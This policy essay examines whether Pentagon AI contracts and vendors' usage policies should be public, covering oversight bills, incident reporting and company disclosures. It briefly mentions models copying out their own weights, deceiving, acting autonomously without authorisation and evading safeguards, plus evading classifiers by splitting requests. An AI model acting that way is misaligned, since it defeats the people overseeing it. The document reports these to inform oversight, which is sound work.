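This is a good guide to what needs protecting. If an agency's questions about one foreign port tripled in a week, anyone who saw the usage logs could guess why. A clause that forbids domestic surveillance gives away much less, because it is written before the agency uses the model and doesn't change with what the agency does. Standard wording reveals even less. If every Pentagon contract allows any lawful use, an adversary who finds those words in one of them learns nothing about that contract in particular.

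Hegseth's memo separates the two kinds of information in much the same way. It names Swarm Forge, a project to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Other initiatives appear only in a classified annex. The Pentagon could divide a contract similarly, putting the use clauses in a public part and the tasks in a classified annex.

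Some use clauses are riskier to disclose. Suppose a contract lets a model propose targets only if a person confirms each one. An adversary who knew this might plan to overwhelm the reviewers or cut their communications. An exemption for offensive cyber operations would suggest that the customer plans to carry them out. The argument justifies withholding clauses like these, but not a ban on surveillance of Americans, because knowing about that ban is of little use to a foreign military. Even when the parties withhold a clause, they could still disclose that they have withheld something.

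OpenAI's conduct is evidence that the parties can separate use clauses from secrets, and that a clause can be safe to publish even when the network it governs is classified. Its February agreement covers classified networks, yet the company published excerpts, and the Pentagon still included OpenAI in the classified-network agreements of May.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI chose which clauses to release. Those clauses refer mostly to public laws and policies, so releasing them was always likely to be safe. The rest of the agreement may well contain real secrets. But OpenAI and the Pentagon would now struggle to argue that all use restrictions must stay secret.

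### Safeguards that work better unseen

A company that described exactly what its classifiers flag would help people evade them. Classifiers make statistical judgements, so someone who knows the threshold can stay just below it. An official who wanted a prohibited analysis could split it into requests that each looked innocent. Criminals and foreign intelligence services could use the same knowledge against the company's public products. This is a good reason to keep thresholds, training examples and the triggers for human review private.

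GSA applied similar reasoning to its own tests of vendors' models. In its March draft, it said the government had no obligation to disclose its benchmarks or methods. Under the June redraft, according to Pullin and colleagues, GSA could withhold them from a contractor until it cited bias as grounds for action against that contractor. A vendor that knew the questions in advance could tune its model to pass. The June rule is a reasonable compromise because the secrecy ends when a contractor has to answer for the results. A similar rule could keep the details of a vendor's safeguards private until a failure leads to a dispute.

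The argument does not cover the list of forbidden uses, since users can't follow a prohibition they have never seen. It also does not cover who can have a safeguard removed. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Confirming or denying this would show the public who has the final say over the filters without revealing to attackers how they work.

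### Trade secrets and negotiating positions

Information is a trade secret if its value depends on competitors not having it. Source code and model weights clearly qualify, and GSA's June redraft explicitly let contractors withhold them, according to Crowell & Moring. A list of permitted uses fits this definition poorly, because no rival could use it to build a better model. Prices have a stronger claim to secrecy, but GSA already announces its discounts on Claude and Gemini.

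Broad confidentiality terms can protect much more than trade secrets. GSA's March draft entitled the government to documents on a model's known biases, limitations and performance, but barred it from disclosing "confidential documentation" from the contractor unless the law specifically required it. The draft did not define "confidential". A company has a fair claim to hide how it built a model, but a weaker claim to hide the model's known failings, especially from people whose benefits or liberty depend on the output.

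A better argument is that disclosure makes bargaining harder. A vendor that makes a concession to one customer may have to make it to the next one who finds out. Public statements can also harden positions. Once Anthropic had announced its red lines and Hegseth had rejected them, neither could back down quietly. Private talks leave more room for compromise, which is a good reason to keep drafts and offers confidential.

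That reason weakens once the parties have signed, because the remaining secrecy benefits the buyer most. The Pentagon can compare all its AI contracts, whereas each vendor may know only its own. Tillipman quotes Altman telling OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." If the contracts were public, he could have checked their terms instead of assuming. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* warned that setting rules contract by contract could leave AI companies "in the dark about how to work with the government".

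The history of GSA's clause is also evidence that a government can settle use terms publicly. Contractors read the March draft, objected to the same provisions and got them removed, which would have been harder if the drafts had been secret. The comparison with the Pentagon is imperfect because GSA was writing standard terms for a whole market, while a prototype agreement may contain much that is unique to one company.

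Another commercial reason for silence is that employees and customers may dislike what they read. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. According to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan, the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new Pentagon agreement, and many staff did not know about it. Losing people who object to a contract hurts a company, but trade secrecy exists to stop competitors from copying. It does not entitle a company to keep customers or staff who would leave if they knew the terms.

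### What disclosure mandates cost

Most of the evidence on cost comes from contractors' comments on the GSA clause. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and warned of disproportionate compliance burdens. It also objected that developers of open-weight models could not realistically meet the obligations that the June draft would pass down to them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

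The clause could favour large firms because it makes a contractor responsible for its suppliers. A large contractor has the lawyers and buying power to get assurances from an AI provider, unlike the 200-person company in Baker Botts's example. Pullin and colleagues add that the provider may have no contract with the government and may not know it is supporting federal work.

GSA responded by narrowing the duties. Under the final clause, contractors must pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If an order is terminated for cause, GSA also caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of that order. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but told Will that several areas "could hamper technology companies" that want to sell to the government.

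These costs come from vetting suppliers, keeping records and taking responsibility for other companies' models. A duty to publish use clauses would add few of them, because the text already exists. Someone would have to clear it for release and update it after each amendment, but that would cost little compared with the value of the Pentagon's agreements. A law could exempt small resellers. Cost is a stronger objection to requiring new material, such as detailed test reports, than to publishing a clause that two parties have already written.

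Opponents of mandates also say that compulsory disclosure rewards careful wording over candour. If every published sentence creates legal risk, they argue, lawyers will write the sentences and the company will promise as little as it can. But careful drafting is a problem without a mandate too, as OpenAI's voluntary disclosure shows. Its amended agreement says that its system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may undo the prohibition, because an analyst could describe information about Americans as a by-product of some other task.

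A comparison of OpenAI and Google gives the objection better support. OpenAI published part of its agreement and faced a boycott. Google's deal drew less scrutiny, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan that on the available evidence it looked "strictly weaker". Executives could conclude that they are better off not disclosing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's designation and would have attracted attention whatever it published. Even taken at face value, it counts against voluntary disclosure more than against mandates, because no company would gain by keeping quiet if all had to publish the same clauses.

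Mandates can also fail if the government drafts them badly. GSA's final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she did not know exactly what this meant, and that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand such requirements. A mandate to publish use restrictions would need to define "use restriction" clearly, or companies would comply by publishing very little.

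### Leaving lawful use to elected officials

Michael's objection to letting one private company set rules for the military is the most principled part of the case for confidentiality. Commanders answer to elected officials, whom voters can remove and courts can restrain, but nobody elected Altman or Amodei. Altman accepts much of this argument, and told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

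Tillipman writes that the government accepted the structure of OpenAI's agreement because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable the model during an operation. She also cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A military that needs a supplier's permission during a battle has a serious weakness, and the Pentagon can reasonably refuse such terms.

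An argument against vendors' vetoes supports secrecy only if the public loses nothing by not seeing restrictions that should have no effect. But people can't tell whether a restriction has any effect without reading it, which is why the dispute over OpenAI's red lines remains unsettled.

The argument also relies on voters to keep officials in check, and Sagar argues that they need information to do that. The Federation of American Scientists calls "lawful" a minimum standard that will look less reliable as AI improves. An agency may legally obtain several datasets, some by purchase, and then use a model to infer people's associations or intentions from the combination. Congress wrote much of the relevant law before this was practical. Voters who want Congress to change that law need to know what agencies believe it allows. If elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, the public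 has a stronger claim to read both the "any lawful use" clause and the government's interpretation of it.

The Pentagon could reply that voters act through their representatives, and Congress can study the details on their behalf. That may be a good reason to give Congress the contracts in confidence, but it doesn't justify letting the Pentagon and its vendors decide what to disclose, because they could then withhold the same details from Congress too.

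## The case for disclosure to overseers instead of the public

One option between publication and confidentiality is to give sensitive facts to people with the authority to demand them and the clearance to read them. The public would get an assurance that someone has checked. Democracies already run much of their intelligence oversight this way. Voters rely on a few legislators to read material that the public can't see and to object when something is wrong.

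Overseers can uncover things that publication would not. A cleared inspector can read usage logs and classifier thresholds that would be dangerous to publish, and can check whether officials did only what the contract allowed. Everyone else then has to take her word for what she found. That is fair if she gets the facts, has the time and skill to understand them, and doesn't answer to the people she is checking. She also needs some way to warn outsiders when a check fails, because otherwise they can't tell whether her silence means that the check was passed.

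### What Congress already receives

Many of the existing duties come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how lawmakers have used it to learn about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act required the Pentagon to brief them within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next year's act added annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to send written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and an estimate of how long the waiver will last.

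The waiver notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. But the Pentagon has to send it only to the defence committees, so anyone else depends on a committee to release it. The committees may also lose track of a waiver, because the Pentagon doesn't have to tell them if the waiver runs past its expected end. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require an update.

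Outsiders may not even know whether an oversight body exists. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, in which senior officials would plan for advanced AI and its risks. At the end of June, no public material showed whether the committee had met. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a cause for concern, since the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. But a committee gives the public little assurance if outsiders can't tell whether it is active or even exists.

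### Congress as the author of the rules

A week before Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that lawmakers should write the limits on military AI themselves, a larger job than reading secret files. He thinks the Pentagon and Anthropic each had a point. A company may choose its customers and its terms, but the military has to control how it uses its tools, and nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell an F-35 and then choose its missions. A company that objects can refuse the business, but its refusal doesn't restrain the government, which can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did in May.

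Rozenshtein also asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a different administration in 2029 and a vendor, such as xAI, that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. A president should be able to drop that vendor. Rules that depend on the conscience of a company's chief executive are less attractive to people who disagree with that executive's politics. Rozenshtein thinks only legislation would stay in place after a change of supplier or president.

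Castro (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He is a vice president at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate supporters. He wants the limits set in "statute and doctrine" but would let vendors' technical safeguards serve as a backstop to the Pentagon's own controls. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to set limits through the defence bill for fiscal 2027.

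This view also puts Congress in charge, but it does not support secrecy, because statutes are public. Castro wants the rules to be clear to the public as well as to companies, and Rozenshtein suggests reporting duties that would show the public how the military actually uses AI. If Congress moved the important limits from contracts into law, fewer contract clauses would be worth disputing, but that would not be a reason to hide the remaining ones.

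A statute can still leave a lot open. The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill repeatedly uses the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Basumallik and colleagues. They cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard doesn't require manual control. A person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Many voters who approved of the phrase would probably not expect that, and they wouldn't learn it from a confidential briefing to a committee.

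### Senator Gillibrand's bill

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) combines public rules with confidential reporting. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced the bill on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee.

The rules are prohibitions that anyone could read without seeing a contract. The Pentagon could not use AI to select nuclear targets or launch a nuclear weapon. It could not use AI to track, score or build files on Americans inside the country, with exceptions for purposes such as cybersecurity and specific threats to military personnel. It could not buy or use autonomous weapons, except for a few types that mostly defend bases, ships and other platforms against incoming attacks.

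The bill also covers data that the government buys, the subject on which The Intercept contradicted OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to analyse such data for the "primary purpose" of evading legal protections for Americans. Like "intentionally" in OpenAI's agreement, that phrase could let officials avoid the restriction by describing their purpose differently.

The reporting duties apply to covered contractors, which the bill defines as companies that develop or provide a frontier model to the Pentagon under a contract or "other agreement". That phrase seems wide enough to include other transaction agreements. However, a model counts as frontier only if the Secretary of Defense designates it, so a reluctant secretary could narrow the law by designating very few. It is also somewhat unclear whether the duties apply to a developer whose model reaches the Pentagon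 only through an integrator such as Palantir, because the integrator holds the agreement.

The Pentagon would have to put a reporting clause into every new agreement from 30 days after the bill became law, and add it to existing ones within 90 days. The clause would cover seven kinds of incident:

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including a model's own attempt to copy them out | 72 hours |
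| A foreign adversary's attempt to get at sensitive information or systems | 72 hours |
| A compromise in the supply chain behind the model | 72 hours |
| Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, system prompts, safety filters or monitoring | 72 hours |
| A material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Concerning model behaviour that the company had not already disclosed to the Pentagon | 7 days |
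| Anything else on which the secretary decides the Pentagon needs timely notice | No deadline set |

Concerning behaviour includes deception, unauthorised autonomous action, and a material increase in a model's ability to conduct cyberattacks or automate AI research. The 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, and the seven-day deadline runs from when the company discovers something that the Pentagon's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think material. Each report must describe what happened and how, how it could affect the military, and what the company is doing about it.

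Reports go to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the secretary passes them on to other offices, including the National Security Agency's AI security centre. The under secretary is Emil Michael, who argued for removing vendors' restrictions. His position hardly matters when a model is stolen, because he wants to know about the theft as much as anyone does. It matters more for the safety stack, because the bill covers an "unauthorized alteration" of safety filters. If officials asked a company to switch a filter off and it agreed, the company would probably have nothing to report.

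The Pentagon must notify the Senate and House armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident on its own. The committees could therefore learn of a theft up to ten days after the company did, and of a dangerous behaviour up to 14 days after. The secretary must also set up procedures to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities whose publication could harm national security.

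Nobody has to tell the public about an incident at any stage, even in a yearly count. The reporting section doesn't exempt the reports from FOIA, so a journalist could request them, but existing exemptions would cover most of their contents.

The committees would also get notice 15 days before the Pentagon first deployed a "high-consequence" category of AI, such as support for lethal targeting or the analysis of people within the United States. The notice would cover the mission, the testing, the safeguards and the people responsible. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could send it up to 48 hours after deployment. The committees would learn more about how the military uses AI from these notices than from anything else in the bill, because the incident reports mainly concern attacks on a model and faults in it. If an official used a properly working model for a forbidden purpose,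 that might not count as a reportable incident. The bill doesn't require the Pentagon to give the committees its contracts.

One procedure in the bill does keep a decision public while protecting the details. To field an autonomous weapon outside the listed exceptions, the Pentagon would have to send Congress a request with a classified annex, and Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. Voters would know what their representatives had approved without seeing the annex.

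### Related text in later bills

In October Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, in a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill keeps the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines but applies to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would also have to describe their security practices, say who can reach their model weights and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards. At least every 90 days they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. Regular certification is harder to avoid than incident reporting, which depends on a company deciding that something serious has happened.

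The sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand spoke of missing guardrails, while Banks wanted to stop insider threats and keep America's lead. This difference may help the bill pass, since both parties can support reporting security failures without agreeing on what the military should do with AI. It also helps explain why such proposals focus on stolen weights and cover use restrictions less.

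A May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a reporting programme for AI incidents within the Pentagon. Its definition of an incident includes a system that operates "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails", so it would cover some misuse that S. 4656 would not. The draft would bar the Pentagon from retaliating against contractors and subcontractors at any tier who report in good faith. It asks for "prompt" reports but sets no deadline in hours or days.

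The draft also comes closer than either Senate bill to informing the public. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Pentagon would send the defence committees an unclassified report with the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective action taken. A committee could release that report without having to get it declassified.

A subcommittee's wording from May is a weak guide to what becomes law. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences.

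### A review body inside the company

Companies could also create their own overseers. Someone who had recently left Google DeepMind designed such a body in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, posted on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. The plan starts from two red lines: the company's AI must not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it must not profile people from bulk data unless they are already individually under investigation.

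Seven people would check government contracts against those red lines. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work on defence or the public sector, and one from outside AI, such as a lawyer who specialises in the law of war. If a contract might involve targeting or profiling, they would review it before the company signed it, normally within ten business days. Contracts for translation or logistics could go ahead and be reviewed afterwards.

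The body could not block a contract. If it found one non-compliant, the chief scientist or chief executive could proceed anyway but would have to explain why in writing. Its only veto would be over changes to the monitoring that detects breaches. The author says the body was deliberately advisory, and gave Google's cloud business two of the seven seats to reduce resistance.

The plan is most useful on classified work. Two or three members with top-secret clearances would read the details and give their colleagues an unclassified summary of their reasoning. If a majority doubted the summary, they could appoint a second cleared reviewer, from outside the company if necessary. A customer that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show the cleared members the legal memoranda behind its intended uses, so that they could see how the government interprets the law.

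The findings would stay inside the company. Once a year, its AI employees would learn how many contracts the body had reviewed and how often the leadership had overruled it. An employee could also ask about the deployment they worked on, and if leaders had overruled a finding against that deployment, the company could not make the employee continue. That gives staff some leverage, and the number of overruled findings may not stay private for long because so many people would know it.

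The plan would also put a company lawyer in every deliberation to make the records legally privileged. Someone suing the company could not obtain them, but the company could release them when they helped its defence. It could then quote its ethics reviews as selectively as Brad Carson thinks OpenAI quoted its contract.

Getting the plan adopted would also be difficult. The author expected Google's cloud division to use any loophole and the Pentagon to resist having any terms at all. A company that demanded legal memoranda while its competitors accepted any lawful use would probably lose the work. A law requiring the same review of every vendor would remove this disadvantage, and the author invites suggestions on how the plan could inform such a law.

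### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make frontier companies assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators who work inside the laboratory. These evaluators could examine a model during development and would depend less on the documents that the company chose to hand over. This largely answers Heidy Khlaaf's objection to companies that assess themselves. Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would regulate, so it would matter who chose and paid the evaluators. They would also learn little about government contracts, because someone who watches Anthropic train a model can't see what a military customer later does with it.

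When only a reviewer sees the evidence, the public can learn from the reviewer's findings but can't fully check them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for an assessment from the same month. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

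That is a plausible reason, and the public still got an outside estimate, a correction to the company's own account, and a clear statement that evidence was missing. But without the hidden data, other researchers have little basis for disagreeing, because they can't tell whether METR weighed that data well or whether the estimate would hold if one particular measurement were removed. If METR had been too generous to Anthropic, or too harsh, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

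The company under review also decided what to redact. A third party could settle disputes over redactions instead, and the evaluator could describe in general terms what each redacted passage contained. Readers would then at least know whether they were missing a table of measurements or a few remarks from staff.

### Whether Congress can get the contracts

These arrangements work only if the overseer can obtain the documents. On 6 July 2026, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to seven of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements: Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren (2026) made eleven requests, the first for the signed agreement and any modifications to it, and set a deadline of 20 July.

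She also asked whether the agreement covered intelligence agencies, and whether it allowed domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. On enforcement, she asked what the company's cleared staff could see of the queries and outputs on a classified network, and whether the company could stop a use that its safety team thought had crossed a red line. The answers would matter as much as the contract's text, because a vendor may have no way to enforce even a good prohibition.

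OpenAI was not among the companies Warren (2026) wrote to, but she asked about it in a letter to Hegseth with the same deadline. She requested the full terms for all eight companies and an explanation of any differences. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered another company wording that it had not offered Anthropic, a question only the Pentagon could answer. She asked for unclassified answers as far as possible.

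Warren wrote that the Pentagon had responded to earlier congressional requests without giving any details of the contracts, except that they allow "lawful operational use". She is a critic of the administration, and her letters record only what information she lacked in July. Other members may have learned more in closed briefings, and later replies could have provided some of the missing details. Even so, her account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public doesn't need to read the contracts because Congress can.

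A letter from a single senator doesn't compel anyone to answer. Subpoenas come from committees, which the majority party controls, and Republicans chaired the Senate committee in 2026. When the president's party also controls Congress, those who can demand a contract may be reluctant to embarrass the administration that signed it, so disclosure to overseers depends on election results in a way that publication does not.

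Overseers inside the Pentagon have also struggled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, examined the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. More reports from contractors would have limited use if the Pentagon had too few people to read them.

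Congress can pressure officials. The Senate's version of the defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to War on the Rocks. A committee that wanted the May agreements could use the same penalty until the Pentagon handed them over.

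## Whether published usage policies describe government use accurately

Most people will never see a Pentagon contract, and Warren's letters suggest that even senators struggle to get one. The usage policies on companies' websites are public, and if they described government use accurately, much of the dispute over contracts would be unnecessary. They describe ordinary customers' rights fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledge in theirs that governments may get different terms, but a reader still can't work out what the Pentagon may do with a model.

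### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI then rewrote the page and removed the ban on military use. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that OpenAI had not announced the deletion. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, told the outlet that a ban on weapons alone could leave OpenAI free to support the systems around them.

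The old ban was clearer but may not have been more accurate. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by the time OpenAI rewrote the policy, there were signs that military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which goes back to February 2021, doesn't help a reader find the deletion. Its entry for 10 January 2024 describes an update to make the policies "clearer" and give "more service-specific guidance".

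By October 2025, customers needed OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence work, according to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also banned developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. That version was in force when OpenAI made its Pentagon agreement in February 2026. A careful reader could tell that OpenAI might approve military work, but not which kinds.

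The current version of OpenAI's usage policy took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI keeps the weapons ban and now requires approval for law enforcement uses too. It forbids customers to build facial recognition databases without consent, identify people in public in real time by their biometrics, or predict crimes solely from someone's profile. OpenAI also says it may exempt particular partners from certain restrictions case by case, and its only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

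This is an improvement, because readers of the weapons ban can now find out that some customers may be exempt. OpenAI still doesn't name those customers or list the restrictions it has lifted for them.

OpenAI sets out the limits that apply even to approved customers in a separate document, the Principles for National Security Partnerships. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. But it does not exclude offensive military operations, and it describes targeting as "not categorically disallowed". Its definition of mass domestic surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it may not cover a programme that a government has authorised and put some limits on.

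The principles also seem looser than OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons systems, which a spokesperson repeated to The Intercept in September 2026. Under the principles, people can decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long, without having to approve each action it takes. Many people would call such a system an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon agreement may be stricter than the principles, or OpenAI may interpret "direct" narrowly, as Shoker suspected in February.

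OpenAI compares its approach to common law, in which decisions about particular cases gradually make the rules clearer. Courts publish their judgments, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its decisions. It promises to share its precedents "with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles.

OpenAI now gives better notice of changes. It posted the current policy 30 days before it took effect, offers a sign-up form for updates, and mentioned the national security changes in its log.

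### Anthropic

Anthropic has been open about exceptions for longer. In June 2024 it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it had written "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for selected agencies. It later described them on a help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. As of December 2025, the page allowed selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but kept every other restriction, including the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, and the design or use of weapons.

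According to the page, Anthropic chose the agencies by considering their legal authorities, the safeguards against misuse, how much independent and democratic oversight they faced, and whether they were willing to keep talking to the company. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 in Anthropic's risk scheme. Anthropic had introduced Level 3 protections in May 2025, but the page gave no rule for government use of models above Level 2.

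Events in early 2026 are hard to reconcile with that page. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for "target identification" and simulated battles during the strikes on Iran. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reports that the military had also used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using the model in Iran.

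Anthropic may have counted target identification as foreign intelligence analysis, or the Pentagon's terms may have been broader than the page described. Either way, someone who read that the ban on using weapons remained would probably not have expected Claude to help find targets.

Anthropic's current policy was online by 21 October and took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans building or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bans tracking people without their consent, and lists facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" as examples. Customers may not use Claude to decide or suggest whom to investigate or arrest, or to pick out content for a government to censor.

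Read literally, those rules prohibit much of what the military reportedly did with Claude. But Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. The December page listed bans that would apply under any such contract, whereas this clause sets no minimum. Readers can therefore tell that the Pentagon's terms on targeting could differ from the general policy, but not whether they do.

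The policy has been a better guide to police use. In September 2025, law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which cited Semafor. The agencies probably complained because the limits affected them.

Anthropic announces updates to its usage policy and keeps old versions online, but its announcements don't cover every change. In *Usage policy update*, from August 2025, Anthropic said it had reworded its law enforcement rules without changing their substance. The Verge compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* and found a change that the post didn't highlight: the weapons section now explicitly banned developing high-yield explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

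That omission did little harm, since the change made the policy more explicit about what it prohibits. Trackers can also make mistakes. ConductAtlas uses a model to write its summaries, and its account of the November 2026 policy presents the ban on weapons development as new, although The Verge had quoted an earlier ban on producing and designing weapons. Readers have to compare the old and new policies to be sure what has changed.

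### Google

In 2018 Google promised not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise on 4 February 2025 and announced new AI principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. Under "Updating AI Principles", the post presented three new "core tenets" but did not mention the removed promise. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post (Fortune, 2025). Senator Edward Markey objected in his *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* that the closest the post came to addressing the promise was a vague phrase about pursuing AI responsibly.

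Google replaced the promise with a balancing test. It would assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and consider whether the work needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. Outsiders could use the old promise to judge a contract, but the new test is of little use to them unless they know how Google weighs the benefits and risks.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) sets the rules for customers. It was last modified on 17 December 2024 and was still in place in August 2026. The policy bans violence and content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but it has no rule on weapons as such and none on government customers. It applies only to Google services that refer to it, so a reader can't assume that it covers Gemini on a classified network.

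Google may also make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". When Google added this language, *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the exceptions as being for educational, artistic, journalistic or academic work. But the wording is broad enough to include national defence, if Google thinks the benefits are large enough.

Google's public statements about its classified Pentagon deal of April 2026 were also selective. A spokesperson's examples of the company's government work included logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. eWeek reported in *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* that the classified networks Gemini was joining also handle mission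 planning and weapons targeting. The examples may all have been true, but they left out the uses people were most worried about.

Google did leave a $100 million military drone-swarm programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. No one could have predicted from the published policy that Google would leave that programme but sign the classified deal.

### Meta and xAI

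Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, prohibited projects related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir.

Meta announced the exception openly and gave examples of the work. Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data (Fortune, 2024). Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was adapting it for national security missions, including planning operations. No other company covered here has named so many government partners and uses in one announcement. Assaad (2024) observed in *Meta now allows military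 agencies to access its AI software* that the exception still appeared to contradict Meta's rules. Someone who read only the policy would have misunderstood which uses Meta allowed.

That risk remains, because Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 was still on its developer site in August 2026. Meta has since released newer models, called Muse, and ConductAtlas recorded separate developer terms for them, first issued in July 2026. Meta also added bans on predictive policing and on scraping faces for recognition databases to the rules for its AI assistants, according to Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*, a newsletter on changes to terms of service. The 2024 announcement concerned Llama, so it does not reliably show what governments may do with Muse.

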